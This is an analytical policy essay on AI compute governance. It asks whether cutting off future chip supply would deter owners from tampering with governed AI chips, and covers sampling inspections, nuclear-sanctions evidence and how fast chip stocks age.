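# Cutting off future chip supply as the penalty for tampering with governed AI chips

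## Governed chips, tampering, and the threat to stop supplying new chips

AI developers train and run their largest systems on specialised processors, or AI chips, which they buy by the hundred thousand. Some researchers propose to govern AI through these chips. A governed chip, in their proposals, has built-in safeguards that report or limit where it is used, by whom, or for what. Tampering means altering the chip so that its safeguards stop working or report falsely. The usual proposed penalty for tampering is a supply cutoff, also called supply denial, in which suppliers refuse to sell the owner any more AI chips.

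Imagine a data centre with a million H100-equivalents, the computing power of a million Nvidia H100 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which puts this site at roughly a gigawatt. It also cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, so a million H100s would be about a twentieth of them. Inspectors sample the chips and find altered safeguards on some. The owner disputes the finding and keeps the chips. The supplier countries then stop all further deliveries.

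The owner has now violated the rules but still has its stock of a million working chips. It has lost only its flow, the new chips it would have received each year. This case is hypothetical, since nobody has built such a data centre out of governed chips. But anyone who proposes governed chips has to explain what happens after an inspection finds tampering, and whether the threat of losing the flow would have been enough to deter this owner.

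### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof chips

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two functions that safeguards could perform. Verification would let a chip's user prove a claim about the chip's work, such as how much computation went into training an AI model, without handing over the data behind it. An operating licence would let the chip work only while its manufacturer or a regulator kept renewing a digital key, as with some office software.

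Commercial chips already contain much of the necessary circuitry. Apple uses it to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone. But manufacturers do not typically design it to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, as CNAS points out, and the owner of an AI chip always has that access.

A tamper-proof chip could not be altered, while altering a tamper-evident chip leaves marks that an inspector can find. CNAS treats tamper evidence as the nearer goal and thinks it could be enough wherever occasional physical inspections are possible. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governance hardware in general, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are keeping their nuclear commitments. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*,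 makes the engineering case that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's protections, but that most ways of doing so leave visible damage the owner would struggle to hide from a later inspection.

Tamper evidence makes it likely that someone will discover tampering, but it will not stop a determined owner. Whether it deters tampering depends on what whoever discovers it can do in response.

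### Finding altered chips by sampling

Inspectors can look for tampering by checking a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a fraction *q* of the owner's chips have altered safeguards and inspectors pick *s* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*s*, assuming that they always recognise an altered chip. If the owner of the million-chip data centre has altered 10,000 chips, or 1%, a random sample of 230 gives inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one. If the owner has altered only 1,000, they need a sample of about 2,300 for the same chance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies the same calculation to chips leaving the factory, where testers who examine one device in a thousand have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

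Shavit estimates how many inspections it would take to catch a more specific offence, a large training run that breaks agreed rules. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it is helping to train, so a single chip from a forbidden run would be enough to prove the violation. Bigger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. If an owner has 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to examine 60 of them a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^26 operations. For the same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which took several hundred times less computation, they would need to examine about 24,300 a year. Shavit also estimates that monitoring ten million chips worldwide for runs of about 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors examining a thousand chips each. By comparison, the IAEA had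 280 active inspectors in 2021.

The inspector checks the serial number to confirm that this is the chip selected in the draw and that the owner has not secretly resold it, then reads the stored records and looks for signs of physical interference. An owner who does not want foreign inspectors in the building could ship the selected chips to a neutral site. The method requires a complete list of chips to draw from, so Shavit calls for a registry of who owns which chip, as do Aarne and Petrie. Governments also need the registry to identify which owner to punish for a violation.

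Tampering is much harder to detect when it involves only a few chips. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one of ten altered chips among a million, inspectors would have to examine more than 200,000. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker who wants to extract a powerful model from monitored hardware may need to compromise only one device. But an owner who wants to train a forbidden model from scratch needs a great many altered chips, so detection looks like the solvable part of the problem in that case.

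### Why the penalty has to come from outside the chip

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that verification cannot physically prevent a violation or force an owner to keep verifying. They say owners comply because they fear some non-technical consequence. The first they mention is "blocking further sales of chips to the relevant entity or jurisdiction", followed by other sanctions and pressure. Their account of inspections mostly assumes that if inspectors can detect an attack, governments can deter it through some form of retaliation.

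Shavit makes a related assumption, that the violator is a "covert adversary", a party that breaks the rules only if it can still appear compliant. By definition, detection is enough to defeat such a party. The owner of the million-chip data centre, however, has been caught and carries on. Where the violator is a company, Shavit can point to the civil and criminal penalties that domestic regulators impose. For agreements between states, the precedent is the START treaties, which worked while both sides gained from them. Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

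The most obvious alternative to a supply cutoff is to switch the chips off remotely. CNAS proposes using operating licences to enforce required checks. If an owner refuses a check, the issuer declines to renew the licence and the chip stops working. In the million-chip data centre, this could shut down every chip whose safeguards are intact, but it may fail on the altered ones because the licence is itself one of the safeguards. It also gives the issuer the ability to shut down somebody else's data centre, a power that Aarne and Petrie describe as letting its holder restrict devices more or less arbitrarily. A government might reasonably refuse to buy chips on those terms.

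Fines require a court that can enforce them against the violator, which is realistic for a company with assets abroad but much less so for a government. Seizure would remove the chips the violator already has, but they sit on the violator's premises, and taking them from a state would mean using force on its territory.

A cutoff is a practical penalty because suppliers can impose it without entering the data centre, winning a lawsuit, or relying on any circuit inside the chip. But every chip already delivered keeps working, including the altered ones. The researcher Haydn Belfield argues that the prospect of losing future chips would still deter tampering. Aarne and Petrie are less comfortable with sanctions in general, because they think the actors most likely to misuse AI are also the least likely to respond to international pressure.

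### The few firms that control supply

A cutoff is possible only because so few firms make what an AI chip needs. Nvidia designs the leading chips and contracts out their manufacture. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost all of the world's advanced logic, the processor part of the chip. It also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the processor to its memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast, stacked memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

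How much a cutoff covers depends on which of these firms take part. If Nvidia alone refuses to sell, or the US government orders it to, the violator gets no more Nvidia chips but may still buy another brand or design its own. To prevent this, TSMC would have to reject the violator's designs, the memory makers would have to withhold HBM, and ASML would have to keep its machines out of the violator's factories. A thorough cutoff therefore requires firms under at least four governments to act together. CNAS regards the small number of allied countries in the chain as an advantage, since few of them need to agree before every cutting-edge chip carries safeguards. The same reasoning applies to a cutoff, though in so small a group the others could not easily make up for a member that dropped out.

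### What exists in late 2026

No full regime of governed chips is in force anywhere. The two American measures that come closest focus mainly on chips' location because they are meant to stop smuggling.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that rent out computing on its processors, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and says it covers over 100,000 data-centre processors, about half a percent of the world total that Epoch AI counted. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free and open source and can check a processor's integrity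 cryptographically. Nvidia had previously opposed tighter controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, writes that the change came just before congressional hearings into reports that the company's most advanced chips had reached China.

International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a hub in Malaysia, faces another layer of compliance there because of a BIS rule of November 2026. Its head of global sales told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped it get approval for chips. A single remark from a law-abiding seller is weak evidence, but it is an example of a buyer willing to accept monitoring to get its next delivery. An owner who already has a million chips is in a very different position.

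The other measure is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it would require a way of tracking the location of advanced AI chips, through facility inspections, company attestations or signals the chips send in response to a ping. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called these mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives told him the company could track its chips.

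The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, points out that on-site audits are only one of the acceptable mechanisms and that the bill calls them "periodic", which does not mean random. An owner who knows the date can move the evidence out before the auditors arrive. The sampling arithmetic above holds only if the owner cannot do this.

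The bill is not yet law. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported in November that three chip measures were candidates for the annual defence bill. Newsroom America lists the Chip Security Act as one of the three under consideration in the Senate. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a slate of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico.

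Even if Congress passes the Chip Security Act, the kind of regime that Shavit or Aarne and Petrie describe would need much more, starting with chips that can prove what they have been used for and an inspectorate with the right to examine them. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari relies on an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. A cutoff also depends on chip manufacturing staying concentrated, which Ansari thinks may not last much longer than this would take.

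## The argument that losing future chips would deter tampering

The argument for a supply cutoff rests on how fast AI hardware improves. An owner with a million good chips today will need newer ones within a few years to keep up with its rivals, and the few firms that make them can refuse to sell. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases a plan for international AI governance on this point.

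In Belfield's plan, an International AI Agency would set standards for the largest training runs and monitor whether states comply. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would stop exporting large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that had not shown it was compliant. The agreement is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Belfield also wants safeguards on the chips and random inspections for tampering. A state that tampered with its chips would therefore no longer be compliant and would lose its imports of them.

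Belfield expects a supply cutoff to hurt because state-of-the-art chips "are hard to stockpile". Each generation is out of date within years or even months, so a company that cannot keep buying new chips cannot compete at the frontier.

The growth of training runs strengthens this argument. OpenAI used about 10,000 times more computation to train GPT-4 than GPT-2, and Belfield cites a forecast that another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. A run of that size would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents. If 20 million of them could finish it in four months, the million-chip data centre would need more than six years, so its owner could no longer compete even if every chip still worked. Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if better algorithms or distributed training made huge clusters unnecessary.

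Chips are easier to withhold than the other ingredients of AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that suppliers can physically keep chips from a buyer, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. The penalty would also be narrow, because state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. Suppliers could stop selling them to a violator without disrupting its trade in ordinary electronics.

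States that comply can keep buying chips, and a state that has lost access can regain it by complying again. Belfield proposes the same bargain for companies. A government could let only developers who accept oversight accumulate the chips needed for a frontier training run.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would reward members differently, by letting them keep using AI chips as long as supervisors can verify that the use is safe. If supervisors can't, the owner must power the hardware off and let inspectors confirm that it stays off. The owner of a million chips would lose far more under this rule, because it covers existing chips as well as future supply, but someone would have to make the owner switch the chips off.

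### Six premises

The argument for a cutoff depends on six premises:

1. The violator is receiving chips that suppliers could withhold.
2. Its stock ages fast, so that within a few years it can no longer do what it wants with the stock alone.
3. It cannot replace the lost supply by making, smuggling or renting chips.
4. Moving its work to other kinds of chip is costly.
5. The suppliers impose the cutoff and keep it in place.
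6. The violator still needs chips when it begins to feel the loss.

Belfield argues directly that chips age fast and would be hard to replace, writing in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and that domestic supply chains were years if not decades away. Belfield also expects that suppliers would not want to supply a "compute haven" that undercut their own rules. The cost of switching and the timing of the loss get much less attention.

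Each premise can be partly true. If a violator can replace a third of the lost chips, the cutoff still hurts, only less.

### When the threat is large enough

Suppose an owner is deciding whether to tamper. Let *G* be what it gains by tampering, compared with complying. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors detect the tampering, and let *q* now stand for the chance that suppliers respond with a cutoff and keep it in place. Let *L* be the size of the loss if they do. On average the owner can expect tampering to cost it *p* × *q* × *L*, so the threat deters tampering when

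*G* < *p* × *q* × *L*

With *p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.5 and *L* = 100, the right-hand side is 40. Tampering is worth the risk for any gain above 40, even though the owner would lose 100 if cut off.

*L* is the discounted value of the chips the owner would have bought, minus the value of the chips it obtains some other way. If *B* is the value of the first group in year *t* and *R* the value of the second, and the owner discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*, then

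*L* = Σ (*B*ₜ − *R*ₜ) / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

Value here means what the chips are worth to the owner beyond the purchase price, since an owner who is cut off keeps the money it would have spent. Most of the six premises affect *L*. Fast ageing raises *B*, because a new chip is worth more to an owner whose old ones have fallen behind. Domestic factories and smugglers raise *R*, and the cost of moving to unfamiliar chips lowers *R*.

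Suppose an owner would have bought chips worth 30 a year for five years and, after being cut off, can find replacements worth 4 a year. The owner loses 26 a year, or just under 100 in total at a discount rate of 10%. The table shows how much the largest gain from tampering that the threat can deter changes when one assumption changes. The figures are invented.

| Case | *p* | *q* | *L* | Largest gain deterred |
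|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 40 |
| Inspectors always detect tampering | 1.0 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Suppliers always impose and keep the cutoff | 0.8 | 1.0 | 100 | 80 |
| Owner finds replacements worth 17 a year | 0.8 | 0.5 | 49 | 20 |
| Owner discounts the future at 50% a year | 0.8 | 0.5 | 45 | 18 |
| Export controls already limit purchases to 6 a year | 0.8 | 0.5 | 8 | 3 |

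Perfect inspection adds only 10 to the starting case, because an owner who is certain to be caught still has an even chance of escaping the cutoff. Random sampling can make detection very likely when an owner alters many chips, so most further improvement would have to come from raising *q* and *L*. The owner with the 50% discount rate might be a government that cares mainly about the next year or two. If it expected a decisive advantage in that time, it might ignore the later loss.

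All of these quantities are the owner's estimates, so an inspectorate that catches 80% of violators does not deter an owner who wrongly believes it can hide. The inequality also treats the owner as indifferent to risk. A cautious company might comply even when the expected gain from tampering exceeds the expected loss.

### Deterring a violator and weakening one

A cutoff that fails to deter an owner can still do some good. If the gain is 60 in the starting case, the owner tampers. If the suppliers then cut it off, its computing power falls further behind its rivals' every year. Criminologists similarly distinguish deterrence from incapacitation. A prison sentence that fails to deter a burglar still prevents burglaries while the burglar is in prison.

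Cutting off future supply incapacitates a chip owner slowly, because the owner keeps its existing chips and the shortfall grows only with each missed delivery. The effect may come too late to stop the use that made tampering worthwhile.

The two aims also call for different policies. To deter an owner from tampering, suppliers have to announce the penalty in advance and convince the owner that it will keep getting chips if it complies. Incapacitating an owner takes no persuasion, and works better the sooner suppliers stop selling. If incapacitation were the only aim, suppliers would refuse to sell even before any violation, as happens under export controls. But a buyer who is already cut off has no future deliveries to lose by tampering.

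### A buyer with little left to lose

*Modeling Selection Bias in Sanctions Efficacy* (Nooruddin, 2002) defines sanctions in the standard way, as the "withdrawal, or threat of withdrawal, of customary trade or financial relations", a definition from the economists Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott. Under this definition, suppliers have nothing to withdraw where there is no customary trade.

The last row of the table shows a buyer in this position. Export controls already limit it to chips worth 6 a year, and it can get chips worth 4 a year elsewhere. It would lose 2 a year in a full cutoff, and a gain of 4 is enough to make tampering worthwhile. Making the threat more convincing would make little difference.

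The strength of the deterrent depends on the chip supply the buyer expects, which may differ from what it received last year. A buyer who thinks governments will tighten export controls regardless of its behavior has less to lose than its current orders suggest. If a buyer has been promised large deliveries, it may have a lot to lose even before the first one arrives.

Belfield wrote in 2024 that the export controls of the time cut off all Chinese access to advanced chips, and presented the Secure Chips Agreement as a way for China to regain some access by giving verifiable assurances. Suppliers would have to grant a buyer in that position access before they could threaten to withdraw it. Belfield thought an International AI Agency made up of US allies, without China, was more likely.

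The threat is much better suited to large importers with few alternatives. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as states that buy many advanced chips, had no effective regulation of frontier AI in 2024, and might resent limits on their access. Both would lose a great deal from a cutoff.

### Evidence from nuclear sanctions

No supplier has yet cut off an owner for tampering with governed AI chips, so there is no direct evidence on whether the threat works. The closest well-studied parallel is American policy on nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that committed the United States to cutting economic and military support to states that sought the bomb. The political scientist Nicholas Miller studied whether this threat stopped states from trying.

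Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, combined a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes. The main explanatory factor was how much each state depended on the United States for its economy and security. Miller expected the threat of sanctions to work on dependent states once the new laws had made it credible.

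Miller's doctoral dissertation (2014) reports statistical evidence that dependent states were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the sanctions policies were introduced. It also reports that the threat of sanctions explains much of the worldwide decline in new nuclear weapons programmes. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards.

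Sanctions that the United States actually imposed usually failed. Miller's 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb* counts 22 cases of sanctions against a nuclear programme that was already under way, and the sanctions succeeded in three of them. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982 and North Korea from 2002.

Miller explains the poor record of sanctions as a selection effect. Leaders consider the likely penalty before they start a weapons programme, and those with the most to lose never start. Suppose twenty states are tempted and the threat deters seventeen, while the other three continue despite the sanctions. Anyone who looks only at imposed sanctions will count three failures and no successes.

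The exceptions fit the inequality above quite well. South Korea and Taiwan had started their programmes before the 1970s laws, when they had little reason to expect sanctions, and gave in once the threat became real. In the terms used for chips, they had underestimated *q*. Iraq, and for a time Iran, backed down when they faced broad multilateral sanctions that cost more than they had expected, so they had underestimated *L*.

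### What the critics dispute

Four scholars reviewed the book in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), and Miller replied. The reviewers broadly accepted that the threat of sanctions mattered but questioned how much of the decline it explains.

Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the NPT came into force in 1970, only a few years before the American laws, so some of the effect attributed to sanctions in comparisons of the years before and after 1976 may be due to the treaty. Miller answered that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started weapons programmes between 1970 and 1976, after the treaty took effect but before the laws did. In a model that included both, joining the treaty and depending on the United States each reduced the odds of pursuing a weapon.

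Julia Macdonald raised a similar problem involving the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose exporting states began restricting nuclear trade in the same decade. Miller doubts that export controls achieve much unless sanctions back them, and asks why these controls would have stopped only states aligned with the United States when Japan, the Soviet Union and the main European suppliers all joined them.

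Macdonald's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the book mostly infers whether a government believed the threat from whether it complied. But a government can believe a threat and defy it anyway. Taiwan, for example, may have carried on because it feared that the United States would abandon it in any case, or because it thought it could keep the work hidden. Miller agreed that the book needed more evidence from inside the governments.

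Jayita Sarkar listed cases in which the United States did not enforce the policy, including Pakistan during the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan, and argued that with so many exceptions the policy did little in practice. Miller acknowledged these exceptions but maintained that the United States threatened and used sanctions far more often after 1964 than before.

I find the pattern across dependent and independent states persuasive enough to take the threat seriously, but the result is harder to apply to AI chips. The United States threatened to withdraw economic and military support that South Korea and Taiwan relied on against dangerous neighbours, whereas a chip cutoff takes away one kind of product. For most states *L* would be much smaller, and Miller's data don't show how a company would respond.

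The selection effect also applies to the million-chip data centre. Its owner knew about the cutoff and tampered anyway, so unless it miscalculated, it is probably one of the owners whom a cutoff hurts least. Aarne and Petrie had a similar worry about malicious actors and sanctions, and Miller's count of three successes in 22 gives some idea of how badly a penalty can perform once the target has already decided to accept it.

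### Whether compliance pays

In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), an essay for CNAS, Miller adds that sanctions deter a government only if it believes it can avoid them by holding back. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War and remained under sanctions. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, although the evidence showed that Iran was complying.

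The same doubt would weaken a chip cutoff. In the starting case, an owner who tampers has a 0.4 chance of losing its supply. Suppose it believes it would have a 0.1 chance of losing supply even if it complied, for an unrelated reason such as a trade dispute. Tampering then adds only 0.3 to its risk, and the largest gain from tampering that the threat can outweigh falls from 40 to 30. If it thinks the chance is 0.4 whether or not it tampers, the threat doesn't deter it.

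The reward can also fail if the buyer expects to receive it even if it tampers. Andrew Coe, another of the roundtable's reviewers, argues that American inducements did not work on France and Pakistan because both expected to get them whether or not they stopped. A chip buyer that is too important to refuse would have the same reason to ignore the offer.

### Selling first to gain leverage

In the nuclear case, states came to depend on suppliers partly through trade. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller argues that civilian reactors make a state easier to punish. Most reactors need enriched uranium fuel, and only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 ran nuclear power programmes. Eleven of the twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. As early as 1957, a US National Security Council report described nuclear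 exports as a way to win acceptance of safeguards. From 1978 the United States sold nuclear goods only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities.

Miller found that 28 states had nuclear energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons. Only five of the states that did pursue weapons had started an energy programme first. This pattern does not isolate the effect of dependence on suppliers, because energy programmes also attract inspectors and intelligence agencies, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect. The leverage can also fade. Writing for the French institute Ifri in 2024, Miller warned that Washington could use nuclear assistance less effectively as its share of the civilian market declined.

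Suppliers could try the same approach with chips by selling governed chips to a buyer they now exclude and waiting until it relied on them, so that they could later withhold new ones. But a data centre keeps running without new chips, whereas a reactor stops when its fuel runs out. After a cutoff, the buyer would keep every chip that suppliers had sold to create this leverage, so the risk of selling first depends on how long those chips stay useful.

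## How fast a stock of AI chips loses its value

The case for a cutoff assumes that chips age fast. Writers on AI hardware use "depreciation" for three kinds of ageing. Chips break, which leaves the owner with fewer. Their resale and rental prices fall. And other buyers install newer chips, which shrinks the owner's share of the world's computing power even if all its chips still work.

In late 2026, how fast a stock of AI chips loses its value depends heavily on how value is measured. Few chips break, and Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, became more expensive to rent in the first half of 2026. But an owner who stopped buying chips would lose more than half its share of the world's computing power within a year.

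### Breakdowns

Few companies publish how often their data-centre chips fail. The best-known record is from Meta's training of its Llama 3 models in 2024. Faults in the graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of AI chip that Nvidia makes, caused about 30% of the disruptions. One extrapolation from that record gives a failure rate of about 9% a year. At that rate, the million-chip data centre would have about 750,000 working chips three years after a cutoff and about 620,000 after five.

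The true loss is probably smaller, because a fault that interrupts a training run doesn't always ruin the chip. But a cutoff would presumably stop warranty replacements and spare parts as well as new chips, so the owner would have to strip some machines to repair others.

Older generations of AI chips stay in use for years. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database doesn't subtract retired chips from its shipment totals, partly because many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, and according to the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the research firm SemiAnalysis still publishes an hourly index of A100 rental prices. The index doesn't measure how many A100s have survived, but enough people still rent them for the firm to track a price.

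### Accounting lives

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it. In 2017 the large cloud firms assumed three or four years. By 2023 Amazon, Google and Microsoft all assumed six, according to the technology site SiliconANGLE.

Since then they have disagreed. From January 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, which added $1.4 billion to its depreciation expense for the year, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Amazon also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. Its explanation for both decisions, quoted in the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet, was that technology was developing faster, particularly in AI. Meta instead extended the expected life of most of its servers to five and a half years,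 which lowered its depreciation expense by $2.29 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Hudson Labs.

Companies' accounting estimates of how long their equipment will last are weak evidence of how long AI chips last. Two well-informed companies assessed similar equipment in the same year, and one lengthened its estimate while the other shortened it. The estimates also cover ordinary servers, and assuming a longer life raises reported profit.

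The investor Michael Burry thinks the economic life of a GPU is two to three years. He estimates that using this figure in their accounts would reduce the large cloud firms' reported earnings by more than $176 billion over several years. According to the National Law Review, Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because that is how long they observe them lasting. SiliconANGLE also rejects the shorter figure, arguing that chips bought for training can later be used for inference, which is running a finished model for its users.

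Fortune (2026) reports a similar criticism from Chris Brightman, an investment manager, who argues that the chips' true lives are much shorter than the five or six years in the accounts. By this standard, a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its yearly depreciation and the cost of the capital tied up in it.

Brightman's test is sensible for an investor deciding whether to buy chips. An owner facing a cutoff has already paid for them and only has to decide whether each chip produces more than it costs to run. A chip can fail the test years before its owner has reason to switch it off.

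### Rental prices

Rental prices show what people will pay to use an old chip, and for a while they supported the idea that chips lose value quickly. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that H100 rentals had dropped from $8 an hour to between $2.85 and $3.50 by December 2025. An index from the company Silicon Data fell 23% between September 2024 and June 2025. The price of a one-year contract fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

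The hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose by almost 40%, to $2.35, by March 2026. Most of the industry had expected prices to keep falling as Nvidia delivered its next generation, Blackwell, which does the same work more cheaply. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some renewals run through 2028. The price rise would have lifted the rental value of the million-chip data centre's stock from about $15 billion a year to about $21 billion, assuming every chip was rented out all the time.

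Prices eased a little afterwards. A measure from the company Ornn peaked at $2.94 on 25 May and then fell by 3% to 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*. The best evidence for the autumn comes from a seller, the rental marketplace Akash. Its page *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), updated in November, puts most on-demand prices between $2 and $7 and cites a median of about $3.39. These prices can't extend the SemiAnalysis series, because on-demand rental is a different product from a one-year contract, but they do suggest that the price hasn't collapsed again.

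A four-year-old chip regained value in 2026, which weakens the premise that a stock of chips loses value quickly. The chip's price rose because of a shortage. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, need a lot of computation, and higher memory prices made new servers more expensive.

A cutoff would make the violator's old chips more valuable to it because it could not buy new ones. There is some sign of this effect in China, where export controls already restrict supply. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) cites press reports that black-market prices there for restricted Nvidia chips more than doubled in the first half of 2026. But a shortage would also raise the value of the new chips the violator was denied, so the penalty would not necessarily be smaller.

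Old chips can also gain value while falling further behind new ones. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz tracked the gap in hourly price between Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, and the older H200. The gap shrank to $0.28 an hour in November 2025, when supply was plentiful, and widened to $1.80 in 2026. Tunguz interprets the wider gap as a sign that older chips lose value when new models need new hardware.

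### The owner's share of the world's computing power

The world had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year before, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in computing capacity over a year at 2.6-fold. If that holds for 2026, the total will reach about 52 million by the end of December, and the million-chip data centre's share of the total will have fallen from a twentieth to about a fiftieth. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of the TPU, the AI chip it makes with Google.

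If the total grows by a factor *g* each year and the owner adds nothing, then after *t* years the owner keeps 1/*g*^*t* of its original share. With *g* = 2.6, that is 38% after one year and 6% after three.

The leading developers' chip stocks have been growing faster than the world's total stock. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. An owner whose stock stayed at a million H100-equivalents would have had two and a half times as much as OpenAI at the end of 2024 and about 60% as much a year later. If OpenAI's stock quadruples again in 2026, as Epoch AI thinks plausible, the owner will have about 15% as much by the end of that year.

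Growth this fast may not last. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep rising quickly after 2026. But the owner's share would keep shrinking even if spending levelled off, because a dollar buys more performance each year. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. If that trend continued and buyers spent the same amount each year from 2027, the owner would keep about 19% of its original share after three years, rather than 6%.

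### Better chips and the largest training runs

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the performance of AI chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, and their energy efficiency roughly 40% a year. In its example for efficiency, the B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, which works out to a slightly slower 32% a year.

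Performance per dollar improves in jumps. It was nearly flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. An owner cut off just before a new generation arrives therefore falls behind sooner than one cut off just after. Nvidia has recently begun shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, which will leave the H100 two generations behind.

Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, defining a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training computation when it came out. For five chip designs, beginning with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. If the H100 followed the median, the last frontier model trained on it would have come out around the middle of 2026.

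Five designs is a small sample, and the time is counted from a chip's release rather than its purchase, so a buyer who takes delivery of a three-year-old design has much less time left. The measure is also based on developers who could buy better chips. A developer without that option could keep training on old chips for longer, though it would need more of them and more electricity than its rivals.

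### Better algorithms

As algorithms improve, an owner can get more useful work from the same chips. *Compute & Hardware*, an online overview, cites an older Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If it doubles every eight months, a fixed stock of chips could do about 2.8 times as much useful work each year as the year before, which is close to the growth rate of the world's chip stock.

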